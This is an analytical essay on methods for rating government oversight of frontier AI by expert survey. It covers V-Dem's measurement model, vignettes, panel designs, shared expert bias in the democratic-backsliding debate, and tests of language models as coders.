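In lateral coding, experts score several other countries for one year, typically 2012. This takes much less time than bridge coding, but the outside experts sometimes rated a country quite differently than its regular experts did. In those cases, the country's estimate jumped in 2012 even though nothing there had changed. Most jumps were well within the credible intervals, but they made the graphs misleading.

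V-Dem first tried leaving the lateral scores out of its priors, which made little difference. It now makes a copy of each country-year that outsiders have scored. The copy includes everyone's scores and helps the model compare the experts' thresholds, while the published estimate uses only the scores of experts who covered several years. As Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge, this counts the regular experts' scores twice for that year. It also leaves the outsiders' scores out of the published estimate, which would in principle be more accurate with them.

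They would rather have lateral coders score every year for every country they cover, but nobody has time to score more than a century. For AI, coders would have to score about four years per country. A short history gives the model less data, but it makes full coverage possible, so a new rating could avoid this problem from the start.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes describe invented cases, so every expert can score the same ones. V-Dem's model treats each vignette as an extra country-year with many more experts than usual. The main difference is that the vignettes' priors have means spaced evenly between -1.5 and 1.5, each with a variance of 1, because V-Dem writes each vignette to fall near a particular boundary between answers.

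Vignettes would probably be the best link for AI. If an expert has a reliability of 1 and the model estimates the vignettes' levels precisely, four vignettes measure the expert's strictness with an error of about 0.5. The average strictness of five experts from the same country would have an error of about 0.22, a much more precise estimate than Marta could provide.

V-Dem's experience suggests some ways this could go wrong. It began using vignettes in 2016, after its original surveys, so experts who had already left never scored them. Scoring them was voluntary for returning experts, whose response rate often approached 80%. For some vignettes, experts disagreed about which of the invented countries was better, so their answers were little help in identifying strict raters. V-Dem has been writing replacements for the worst vignettes.

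Marquardt and Pemstein add that vignettes work only if everyone understands them in the same way, which could be difficult in a field with so few regimes. An invented institute that tests models under voluntary agreements will remind many experts of Britain's, and they may score Britain instead of the vignette.

Vignettes also take time. With three questions on each of the eight parts of oversight and a vignette for each of four boundaries, every expert would have to read 96 vignettes. Writing them only for the few most important questions would be more realistic.

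### When the model beats the average

Marquardt and Pemstein used simulations to test whether the model is worth using. They treated V-Dem's average scores on political killings as the truth and simulated experts who scored those countries with known errors. The experts' reliability varied not at all, moderately or a lot. Their thresholds were either identical or differed, moderately or a lot, in one of three ways: by a constant shift, at random, or at random but always in a strict or lenient direction. Marquardt and Pemstein ran each of the 21 combinations three times. In the worst combinations, about 18% of the experts tended to give higher scores to worse cases.

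They then compared six versions of the model with the simple average and with another scaling method, using mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth). They also repeated the test with more links between countries and with none.

| Links between countries | What the experts scored | Average case had links to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in V-Dem | V-Dem's actual mix | 7 other countries | The full model matched the average when experts were alike and beat it as they became more different |
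| As many as possible | The same countries, in every year | 24 | Every method did better, and the model's lead was often small unless experts differed a lot |
| None | One country each, in every year | 0 | The model still beat the average, but large errors remained when strictness varied a lot |

Even without any links, the model can estimate which experts on one country are careless, and this probably accounts for most of its advantage over the average.

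These results may be too optimistic for ratings of AI oversight. The simulations covered 174 countries and more than a century, and each simulated expert was equally reliable on every country. Marquardt and Pemstein expect real experts to be more reliable on the cases they know best. In the real data, they found that estimates from different methods agreed less in cases with fewer than five experts, so the choice of method matters more when experts are scarce.

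Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang (2015), in *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys*, used simulations to study how many links a model needs when thresholds differ between countries and some countries' levels never change. This combination would be common in ratings of AI oversight, because experts on a government that does nothing will answer 0 every year, which reveals almost nothing about their higher thresholds. Marquardt and Pemstein cite this study for the warning that missing links can "dramatically bias" the estimates. Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang also developed algorithms for choosing the most useful links. An expert who connects an isolated country helps more than one who connects two countries that already share experts.

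None of this gives a safe minimum number of links for ten jurisdictions. A team could estimate one before recruiting anyone by simulating its own design with invented experts whose strictness differs by country, then checking whether the model recovers the oversight levels set in the simulation. If it doesn't, it won't recover the real levels either.

### How many experts are enough?

V-Dem aims for at least five experts per case. Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations don't test this number, because they mostly kept V-Dem's staffing of six or seven experts for a typical case. The precision formula for V-Dem's model gives a rough guide. If the thresholds are known, the standard deviation of a country's estimate would be:

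| Experts | Reliability of 1 | Reliability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The prior alone has a standard deviation of 1, so a single expert with a reliability of 0.5 adds very little to it.

In the notes to its data up to 2023, V-Dem strongly advises against using point estimates based on three or fewer ratings and suggests removing them before any analysis. For some subjects, including academic freedom, V-Dem itself deletes cases with fewer than three experts. Its main concern is turnover among the experts. Larger errors only partly explain its caution, since the error in the table rises only from 0.41 with five experts to 0.50 with three.

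Turnover matters more when there are few experts. When an expert's successor is more generous, both the scores and the prior rise, because the prior starts from the average score. By a rough calculation, a successor who sees the country as one unit better raises the estimate by about 0.2 with five experts, 0.33 with three and a full unit with one. Turnover would probably be high in an AI rating, since experts could easily leave to join a developer or a government.

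Five local experts per question therefore seems a sensible minimum, but a team may be able to find that many only in the United States, China, Britain and the EU. For other jurisdictions, it would have to publish scores it knows are fragile or use a different design.

### One panel for every jurisdiction

The simplest alternative is to have the same people score every jurisdiction, as the Future of Life Institute does for companies in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. The panel included machine learning professors such as Stuart Russell and governance specialists such as Robert Trager. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to the panel, along with answers to a survey that five of the companies returned. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered and decided for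 themselves how much each indicator mattered.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains, without fitting a statistical model or reporting uncertainty intervals. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI had 2.28 (a C), and Mistral came last with 0.33 (an F).

A simple average works better here than it would for V-Dem, because a reviewer who is strict with every company lowers all nine scores together and hardly changes the ranking. But reviewers didn't all grade every domain, so a comparison between domains may partly reflect who graded them. Stricter reviewers may partly explain the institute's finding that existential safety is the weakest domain, though the grades there are so low that strictness is unlikely to be the only reason.

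Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Four companies' overall grades fell and one rose between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, but the institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer in that time. Companies had weakened some of their safety commitments, so the falls may well be real, but a stricter panel would produce the same pattern. Outsiders can't check this by comparing grades from the reviewers who took part in both editions, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

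Intervals would also have helped with scores near a grade boundary. The letter grades appear to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ (2.3) by 0.02. If six reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its total would have risen by about 0.03, enough for a C+.

A panel of outsiders has less local knowledge than national experts. Suppose 12 outsiders have a reliability of 0.5, while five local experts in each country have a reliability of 1. The error in the gap between two countries would be 0.82 for the panel and 0.63 for the local experts if all national groups were equally strict. The local experts lose their advantage once the groups' average strictness varies with a standard deviation of more than about 0.37. That standard deviation is 0.20 or 0.45 under the two readings of V-Dem's own prior, so it is unclear which design is better until someone measures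 how much strictness differs between countries. Vignettes would be a good way to do that.

There is some evidence that experts who live outside a country aren't much worse at rating it. *What makes experts reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2019) examined six randomly chosen V-Dem questions and found that living outside the country had no consistent effect. Experts who scored more countries were less reliable on three questions, more reliable on one and no different on two. Confident experts tended to be more reliable on five of the six questions, and experts who thought Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic tended to be less reliable on four. But reliability here means following the same pattern as other experts, and outsiders may do worse on AI because a government's tests of an unreleased model are much less public than political events.

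Panellists may also have ties to the governments they rate. On the institute's panel, David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute, and Yi Zeng is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. These ties matter less when they grade companies, but in a country rating Krueger would have to skip Britain and Zeng would have to skip China, or readers would have to trust their impartiality. If they skip a country, not every expert rates every country, and simple averages become a less fair way to compare countries.

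The workload could also be heavy, since scoring 24 questions for 40 country-years takes 960 answers per person. Asking only four questions, one each on sight, technical capacity, legal power and willingness to use that power, would reduce this to 160.

### Paired comparisons

Instead of asking panellists to place each country on a scale, a team could ask which of two governments knows more about models before their release. Strictness then doesn't matter, because the expert uses no thresholds. If two countries' levels are zA and zB, an expert with reliability β picks A with probability

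P(A over B) = F(β(zA − zB)/√2)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. With a reliability of 1, an expert picks A 64% of the time if it is 0.5 ahead, and 92% of the time if it is 2 ahead. Ten jurisdictions make 45 pairs, which is manageable for one year.

Pemstein and colleagues are investigating pairwise comparisons for V-Dem. They think experts may find these easier, because they might be able to rank two countries without being able to place either on a scale. They also cite earlier work in which even non-experts' rankings of pairs produced reasonable scales.

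The main drawback of comparing countries in pairs is that it doesn't measure the absolute level of oversight. If every government's oversight were terrible, the comparisons would still rank one first, and if they all improved equally, the ranking wouldn't change. A team could recover some of this information by including vignettes and earlier years among the pairs, for example by asking whether Britain in 2026 is ahead of Britain in 2024, or of an invented country where officials see all the test results. Unanimous answers would be another problem, because if all 12 panellists put Britain above a country with no testing at all, their answers show the order but not the size of the gap.

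### Stronger pooling

Assuming that experts are alike in more ways, which is called pooling, can also reduce the data a model needs. V-Dem's prior already does some pooling by keeping the thresholds of experts from the same country close together.

The most useful step for a small field may be to replace each expert's four thresholds with a single shift, so that a strict expert is equally strict at every threshold, and to assume that all experts are equally reliable. With 50 local experts, the model would then have 50 shifts, four shared thresholds and 40 levels to estimate, or 94 unknowns instead of 290 for 200 scores.

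In Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations, model versions with one shift per expert did worse than versions with separate thresholds in most conditions, but better when some experts were extremely strict or lenient across the board. Versions that assumed equal reliability did about as well as the others, but much worse when reliability varied a lot. A small team could therefore start with the simple version if it screened its experts carefully.

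Another option is to pool each expert's answers across questions, assuming that someone who is strict about testing is also strict about incident reporting. This would give the model many more answers for estimating how strict each expert is. But the assumption may well fail, since a lawyer might know exactly what a good statute requires and still be easily impressed by a laboratory.

Pooling can't replace links between countries. Strong pooling can even hide a lack of links, because assuming that everyone is alike narrows the intervals.

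For ten jurisdictions, it would make sense to start with a panel of about 12 experts who score every country and year. The panel and a few local experts would also score the same vignettes for the most important questions. The local experts could also give the panel a file of evidence on their country, as the Future of Life Institute's staff do for companies. This would help panellists who know little about, say, South Korea, but if all 12 rely on the same file, a mistake in it could mislead them all.

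## What if the experts are wrong in the same direction?

V-Dem's model would not detect the error if the same file misled all 12 panellists, because it assumes that experts make random mistakes but are right on average. Pemstein and colleagues write that the model "largely assumes away" any systematic bias other than differences in thresholds.

### What more experts can't fix

Suppose ten experts rate a country, and each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the error in their average rating has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32.

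Now suppose that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they read the same newsletters. We can split each error into a shared part with a variance of 0.3 and a private part with a variance of 0.7. Averaging over n experts divides the private variance by n but leaves the shared part as it was:

standard deviation of the average = √(0.3 + 0.7/n)

For ten experts this is √0.37, or 0.61. An average of independent experts would be equally accurate with only 1/0.37 of them, or 2.7.

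| Experts | Error if independent | Error with correlation 0.3 | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.55 | 3.3 |

V-Dem's credible intervals would not reflect an error that the experts share. With ten experts whose reliability is 1, the model would report a standard deviation of about 0.30, while the true error would be about 0.6. A 68% interval would contain the true value only about 40% of the time. The model would also treat the shared error as a real difference between countries or years and estimate the experts' reliability at about 1.2, which would make the interval even narrower.

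The harm from a shared error depends on what the error applies to. If the experts are too harsh on every government equally, the ranking doesn't change. If they become harsher over time, every government's oversight seems to get worse.

| Shared error | Comparing countries in one year | Comparing years in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all countries, constant | Cancels out | Cancels out |
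| Same for all countries, changing | Cancels out | Misleads |
| Specific to one country, constant | Misleads | Cancels out |
| Specific to one country, changing | Misleads | Misleads |

### Is democracy declining, or are experts gloomier?

Political scientists have debated whether expert ratings of democracy contain a shared error that changes over time. V-Dem and others report that the world has become less democratic since about 2012, a trend known as democratic backsliding. In 2024, the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a special issue on whether democracy has in fact declined or the experts have become more pessimistic.

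Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, started the dispute. They looked for indicators that several qualified people with the same information would code in the same way, such as whether the governing party lost an election. They call these objective. Using existing databases, they tracked the indicators from 1980 to 2021 where data allowed:

| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the governing party loses | Rose until about 2000, then no clear trend |
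| The winner's share of votes or seats | Generally fell |
| Multiparty competition (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits | 60 in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rose from about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Fell from about 2008 |

Little and Meng also combined 12 indicators into an index, which in 2020 was almost as high as it had ever been. The averages from V-Dem and from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, had declined modestly. But when Little and Meng weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, mainly because of India and China.

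The experts' shared bias may have changed. News coverage of backsliding has grown, and abuses are easier to see online. Experts may also have raised their standards, or may want to fit their own country into a global story. If all experts' ratings shift by the same amount for these reasons, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in the bias. V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always harsh, but not for experts who all become harsher together.

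The rival explanation is that leaders now undermine democracy in subtle ways that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng reply that if subtle methods worked, incumbents would be winning more elections, and they aren't. This argument is good but not conclusive, because incumbents might have governed worse and cheated more, so that the two effects cancelled out. Little and Meng acknowledge this but know of no evidence for it.

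### V-Dem's reply

Ten members of the V-Dem team, including Knutsen and Marquardt, responded in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They criticised the objective index and then tested their own experts for what they call "bad-vibes bias".

The index produces some absurd scores. China got a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, which includes the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four of the 12 indicators had data for China and all four were easy to satisfy. Turkey's best year was 1980, when the army seized power. Little and Meng had said the index was only for summarising global trends, so these cases are less damaging than they would be for a country rating.

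Missing data are a bigger problem for estimating a trend. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of country-years lacked at least a quarter of the indicators, and that gaps were more common where V-Dem's scores were falling. A global average could therefore leave out some of the countries that were getting worse. But this argument uses V-Dem's scores to identify those countries, and the accuracy of those scores is in dispute.

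Objective indicators also require more judgment than the name suggests. In one of the election databases that Little and Meng used, two coders agreed in 83% of cases on average, but in only 58% for the indicator with the lowest agreement.

Their tests of the experts are more relevant to a new rating:

- **Is the decline uniform?** From 2012 to 2022, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11, with no clear change in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression fell much more often than scores for vote buying. This counts against a bias that lowers every score equally. A pessimistic mood could still have more effect where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is for freedom of expression.
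- **Do experts lower their old scores?** V-Dem lets experts revise past ratings. Between the 2019 and 2023 editions, fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any score on the 23 indicators in the index, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. But experts who became stricter might apply the new standard only to new years and leave the old scores alone.
- **Do countries' scores move together more than before?** The spread of one-year changes across countries has, if anything, grown. But adding the same amount to every country's change would leave the spread as it was, so this test can't detect the simplest form of the bias.
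- **Do experts disagree in a pattern?** Disagreement on whether elections were free and fair was greater in recent years and in less democratic countries. There was no such pattern for election boycotts, which are easier to observe. This suggests that vague questions are more vulnerable, though disagreement is only a weak sign of bias.

Knutsen and colleagues find little or no evidence of the bias, but they acknowledge that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, the model probably could not correct for the shift.

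### Are the experts who code unusually pessimistic?

A rating can also go wrong because of who agrees to take part. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues examined this in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, using surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy. The group emails about 10,000 political scientists at US universities, and 500 to 1,000 usually respond. Most of the researchers belong to the group, and they acknowledge that if worried experts bias the ratings, they may be among those experts.

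Political scientists who answered many surveys rated American democracy about the same as those who answered only one. In October 2022, the average rating out of 100 was 66 among political scientists who tweeted about American democracy every week, 68 among other political scientists on Twitter, and 65 among those not on Twitter.

In the mid-2023 survey, 544 respondents answered a question about whether they had coded for V-Dem. Of these, 44 had done so, 16 had declined an invitation and 484 had never received one. Respondents V-Dem had invited gave higher democracy ratings than the others for 12 of 13 countries. Those who had coded or were willing to do so gave higher ratings than the unwilling for all 13.

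So V-Dem doesn't seem to recruit the gloomiest political scientists, at least in the United States. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether the whole profession has become too gloomy. Another limitation is that the surveys began in 2017, after the suspected bias would have started.

### Predicting expert scores from facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to estimate what the scores would have been if standards had not changed. Two of the four researchers, Gerring and Pemstein, also co-wrote V-Dem's reply. The team trained a machine-learning model on data from before 2000 to predict democracy scores from 26 observable facts about elections and parties in 167 countries, then used it to predict the scores from 2000 to 2022. The later predictions used no expert ratings from those years, so a recent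 wave of pessimism among experts could not affect them.

| Global average (0 to 1) | Peak | 2022 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, actual | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 | 0.037 |
| V-Dem, predicted from facts | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 | 0.011 |
| Freedom House, actual | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 | 0.060 |
| Freedom House, predicted from facts | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 | 0.011 |

The decline predicted from the facts starts about five years later than the decline in V-Dem's scores and is less than a third as large. But the gap between the scores and the predictions in 2022 is only 0.048, and most of V-Dem's scores lie within the uncertainty of the predictions. Freedom House's gap is 0.115. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that its methods changed around 2006, when it reworded questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23.

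The method assumes that the facts are related to democracy in the same way as before 2000. If modern autocrats have learned to keep elections looking normal while silencing critics, the predictions will be too optimistic. Weitzel and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because silencing critics should eventually help the ruling party win. They suggest that "stasis" would be a better headline than "backsliding."

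### An experiment on the experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the suspected cause directly. In 2024, they added a short survey to V-Dem's questionnaire. About a fifth of eligible experts (334) completed it, and 88% of them thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade.

About half of the experts, chosen at random, answered the question about global democracy before the one about their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If thinking about the world makes experts gloomier about the country they know, the first group should rate their own country lower. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group averaged 0.31 for their country and the second 0.35. The difference of 0.04 was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 worse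 to 0.02 better.

The survey also asked about the quality of the country's restaurants, and there the order did matter, with averages of 0.63 and 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues infer that a gloomy question can make experts feel worse about restaurants without changing their judgments in their own field.

This is encouraging, but the test was mild. Nearly all the experts already believed that democracy was declining, so asking about it only reminded them of that belief. A decade of bad news could have a much larger effect than the order of two questions.

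They also compared the experts' opinions with the scores those experts had given for 2012 and 2023. Experts who saw more decline worldwide recorded somewhat more decline in their own country, but their opinions about that country predicted the recorded change better. In a simulation, a group as pessimistic as the real one recorded a typical change of -0.03 on a scale from -1 to 1, and an equally optimistic group recorded 0.04.

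Marquardt and colleagues say pessimism plays a minor role at most. But the real experts' average change on these indicators was also only -0.03, so if pessimism caused the difference in the simulation, it would be enough to explain the whole average decline. The causation may well run the other way, though, since an expert who watches democracy weaken at home may conclude that it is weakening everywhere.

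### What is still unresolved

In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their response to the special issue, Little and Meng point out that nobody disputed their finding that electoral competition has not declined, and that none of the replies directly tested for a bias that changes over time. Both points are fair. The 2025 experiment came closer to such a test, but it tested the effect of a single reminder rather than a change over years.

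The evidence makes a large bias in V-Dem's scores unlikely, especially for individual countries with steep declines. It can't rule out a small bias, which matters because the global decline is also small. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow 2025), a philosophical study of the dispute, compares measuring democracy to the early measurement of temperature. Scientists started from unreliable sensations of heat and used each result to improve the next instrument. Expert scores and observable facts could correct each other in a similar way, but AI oversight has no long run of older scores to train a model like the one Weitzel and colleagues used.

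### Standards that shift

V-Dem's historians often rate the years 1900 to 1920 more generously than modern experts do, which shows that a whole group can use a different standard without knowing it. V-Dem can detect the difference only because both groups scored the same years.

Suppose a historian's average for a country in those years is 3.0 and the modern experts' average is 2.4. V-Dem subtracts 0.6 from the historian's scores when it calculates the prior, so a 2 for 1850 counts as 1.4. The main calculation still uses the original 2, along with the historian's answers to the vignettes. Pemstein and colleagues warn that this may not remove the whole difference.

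Better information can lower scores, just as higher standards can. Little and Meng cite Christopher Fariss, who argued in 2014 that human rights groups had become better at finding abuses, which made governments look worse. His model lets standards change over time but requires some variables that the change doesn't affect. A new whistleblower law for AI companies could similarly reveal long-standing weaknesses and lower a country's score just as its oversight improved.

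An agency's score could fall for at least three reasons: the agency got worse, AI models outgrew its abilities, or the experts became stricter. A scale tied to the current frontier should reflect the first two. A fall caused by stricter experts is an error, and it is hard to separate from the effect of new models because experts raise their standards partly in response to those models. An expert who thought a month of government testing impressive in 2024 might think it negligible in 2026, either because the new models take longer to test or because the expert has got used to governments testing models.

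Even a slow drift in the experts' shared strictness would matter. If it rose by 0.1 a year on the latent scale, every country would appear to fall by 0.4 in four years, about one standard deviation for a country with five reliable experts.

The most direct check would be to give the same experts the same vignettes every year. A vignette's facts never change, so if its scores fall, the experts' standards have risen. Researchers could then adjust the thresholds for each year. But experts may remember their earlier answers, and because vignettes give them the facts, this check can't detect whether news coverage has distorted their view of real countries.

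### Why AI policy experts might share errors

Many people who understand frontier AI work or used to work for its developers, or receive money from them. Others work for campaign groups or depend on funders who worry about catastrophe. A developer's employee may rate the current regime highly because a high score weakens the case for new laws, while a campaigner may rate it low for the opposite reason. An official who helped build a testing institute may overrate what it can do.

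Academics have interests too. Weitzel and colleagues note that warnings about democracy can bring its scholars attention and funding. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk could benefit from alarming scores in the same way. Ratings could be skewed even if every expert is honest, because people who think a problem is serious are more likely to choose to work on it.

AI experts also disagree much more about the danger than political scientists do about the value of free elections. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and power.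 The two clusters may therefore also differ in what they have read.

Shared bias could affect scores even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a panel has eight worried experts, who rate every regime 0.5 too low, and four relaxed ones, who rate every regime 0.5 too high. The average error is -0.17. If four relaxed experts replace four of the worried ones, the average error becomes +0.17, so every country appears to improve by a third of a point. The model would correct some of this if the experts scored enough cases in common, but it can't identify which camp has the right standard.

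National and party loyalties are another source of shared error. V-Dem's domestic experts tend to rate their countries more harshly than foreign experts do, but competition between the United States and China could make AI experts kinder to their own side. American experts might also share a party's view of its opponents. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that political scientists' ratings of 30 features of American democracy correlated at about 0.8 with those of Democratic voters throughout their surveys. The correlation with Republican voters' ratings fell sharply from autumn 2019 and partly recovered in late 2022. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since Democrats may have judged more accurately. But if AI policy experts lean the same way, readers will reasonably ask whether a lower score after the repeal of Executive Order 14110 reflects the repeal itself or the experts'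 opinion of the president who ordered it.

In repressive states, experts may be afraid to criticise the government. According to Crasnow, V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous for this reason, and it uses experts from elsewhere for countries such as North Korea. Anonymity protects people less in a small field. If only six people in a country know how its AI agency works, officials could guess who gave the low scores, so the experts might all raise their scores out of caution. Replacing them with exiles could produce the opposite error.

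### Remedies and their limits

Recruitment rules can reduce shared error by drawing experts from groups that are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a group and none between groups:

| Ten experts | Error of the average | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| All from one group | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Two groups of five | 0.47 | 4.5 |
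| Five groups of two | 0.36 | 7.7 |

Ten experts from five groups would give a more reliable rating than a hundred from one. Organisers could therefore limit how many panellists share an employer or main funder, require panellists to declare their interests every year, and bar them from scoring a government they work for. But groups overlap, and all of them may have read the same company reports. Strict rules would also exclude some of the best-informed people in a field that already has too few of them. Replacing the experts with language models wouldn't avoid the problem, since the models learn from much of the same material.

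Panellists could also record the evidence behind each score. Gorokhovskaia reports in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that Freedom House changes a score only when its analysts' input meets specific criteria, which makes it harder to lower a country's rating on an impression alone. Written reasons would also show when ten experts relied on the same newspaper article, which should count as one piece of evidence. But people can find reasons for a score they have already chosen, and written reasons could reveal the identity of an expert in a repressive state. Criteria don't guarantee accuracy either, since Freedom House's scores drifted furthest from the observable facts in the comparison by Weitzel and colleagues.

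Factual anchors are probably the most useful remedy. Little and Meng recommend more specific questions, which they expect to produce less bias. The specimen question about sight is an example. Staff could also give experts a list of what had changed since the previous year and ask them to explain any score that changed when the list showed no change. But experts might then score only what is on the list and miss unpublished practice, which is the reason for consulting them.

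Finally, the rating could include separate results for developers' employees, academics, campaigners and government staff, and for experts who are more and less worried about catastrophe. If the groups gave Britain similar scores, a reader could largely rule out a bias specific to one of them. If the scores differed, a single average would hide how much the result depends on which experts were asked.

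With a small panel, though, only large differences between groups would be detectable. If 12 experts with a reliability of 1 were split into three groups of four, the difference between two groups' averages would have a standard error of 0.71, so a gap of less than about 1.4 could easily be chance. Small groups would also make individual experts easier to identify, and governments and companies could quote whichever group suited them.

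## Could language models do the coding?

Language models could ease the shortage of qualified experts, since they can score every country in a few hours for very little money. They won't remove shared error, but they could be useful if their scores are close to those of good experts.

### Two models that scored 171 countries

In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B answer 53 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries for 2023. The prompts included V-Dem's exact wording and answer scales, but no examples and no documents about the countries. V-Dem published its scores for 2023 after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised them. The exercise cost less than €150, while human coders would probably have cost tens of thousands of euros.

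Weidmann and colleagues calculated the correlation between each model's answers and V-Dem's scores separately for each country, across the 53 questions. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. These figures measure how well a model separates a country's strong points from its weak ones. A rating also depends on how well a model orders countries on a single question, which they don't capture.

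Each model also differed from the experts in a consistent direction. GPT-4o's scores were 0.28 lower on average and too low in about 80% of countries. Llama's were 0.5 higher on average and too high in 97% of countries. These differences are large for scales that typically have four or five answers.

Both models matched the experts almost perfectly where the experts agreed, and deviated most where the experts disagreed. The scale may explain part of this. A strict rater and a lenient one will both give Denmark the top score on most questions, so differences in strictness show up mainly in the middle of the scale. Either way, the models helped least with the countries that are hardest for V-Dem to score.

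Averaging the two models' answers reduced the difference from the experts to about 0.1, but only because GPT-4o's answers were too low and the other model's were too high. The average of two models like GPT-4o would still have been too low. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure each model's bias before combining models. That requires human scores for comparison, which nobody has collected for AI oversight.

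### Newer models

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the exercise in autumn 2026 with three newer models. One of them, JEV, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 |
| JEV | 0.68 |

Denney and DiGiuseppe recalculated the figures for the two older models, which is why GPT-4o's is slightly lower than before. GPT-6 Luna did no better than GPT-4o, even though V-Dem had published the 2023 scores before OpenAI trained Luna, which might have memorised some of them. But Luna is a low-cost model, and all five models answered from memory. The strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better with access to the web.

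All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. This is a bad sign for using them to score AI oversight, where the changes are recent and often what readers most want to know.

### An index scored with models

Language models have already helped score countries on an AI subject with very little data. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how prepared 30 countries and the EU are for the possibility of sentient AI. It covers six categories, including policy and research, each with a written rubric. Language models scored the jurisdictions, some of them several times, and an advisory board and outside consultants then reviewed the scores and the models' reasons over several rounds. The United Kingdom scored highest, with 49 out of 100.

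The scores varied a lot between runs. For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three runs, the standard deviation averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. With every other score unchanged, its best run would have put it first and its worst 19th, where it actually finished. Rost advises readers to rely on broad tiers rather than exact ranks.

The review is also weak because reviewers saw the models' scores before forming their own, so they may have corrected obvious mistakes and accepted the rest. Rost acknowledges that nobody scored the jurisdictions independently, so we can't tell how often a human expert would have reached the same answer.

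Some countries also scored well for activity on related subjects. Mexico got the highest policy score, 62, mainly for its bills and proposals on AI regulation in general. China came joint fourth on institutional engagement because of its AI ethics committees, though Rost notes that these don't deal with AI consciousness. A model scoring frontier oversight could similarly give credit for a privacy regulator or a national AI strategy when it found nothing more relevant.

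One underlying factor accounts for 71% of the variation across the six categories. Rost interprets it as general readiness, but it could also arise if the models' answers in every category reflected a country's overall reputation. In a rating of oversight, that reputation effect would hide the cases that matter most, such as a country with excellent testers but no power to stop a release.

### What models remember about national AI

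Scoring oversight requires facts about each country, and two audits have tested whether models can supply such facts. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked a small model, Llama-3 8B, 1,704 questions about AI in 213 countries in 2025. The model gave a figure in only 11.4% of its answers, and Hung did not check whether those figures were right. Reviewers pointed out that the model's training data did not cover 2025.

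The second audit was much better. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested four larger models on 18 indicators for years between 2010 and 2023, including AI publications, laws passed and the computing power used to train models. Hung asked each model for about 2,990 facts, each in three wordings, and counted a figure as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. Of the 35,880 answers, 27.4% were correct and 71.8% gave a wrong figure. Fewer than one in a thousand were "I don't know" or the equivalent.

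| Model | Wrong figures | Same result when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 61.2% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.5% | 88.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.1% | 93.8% |

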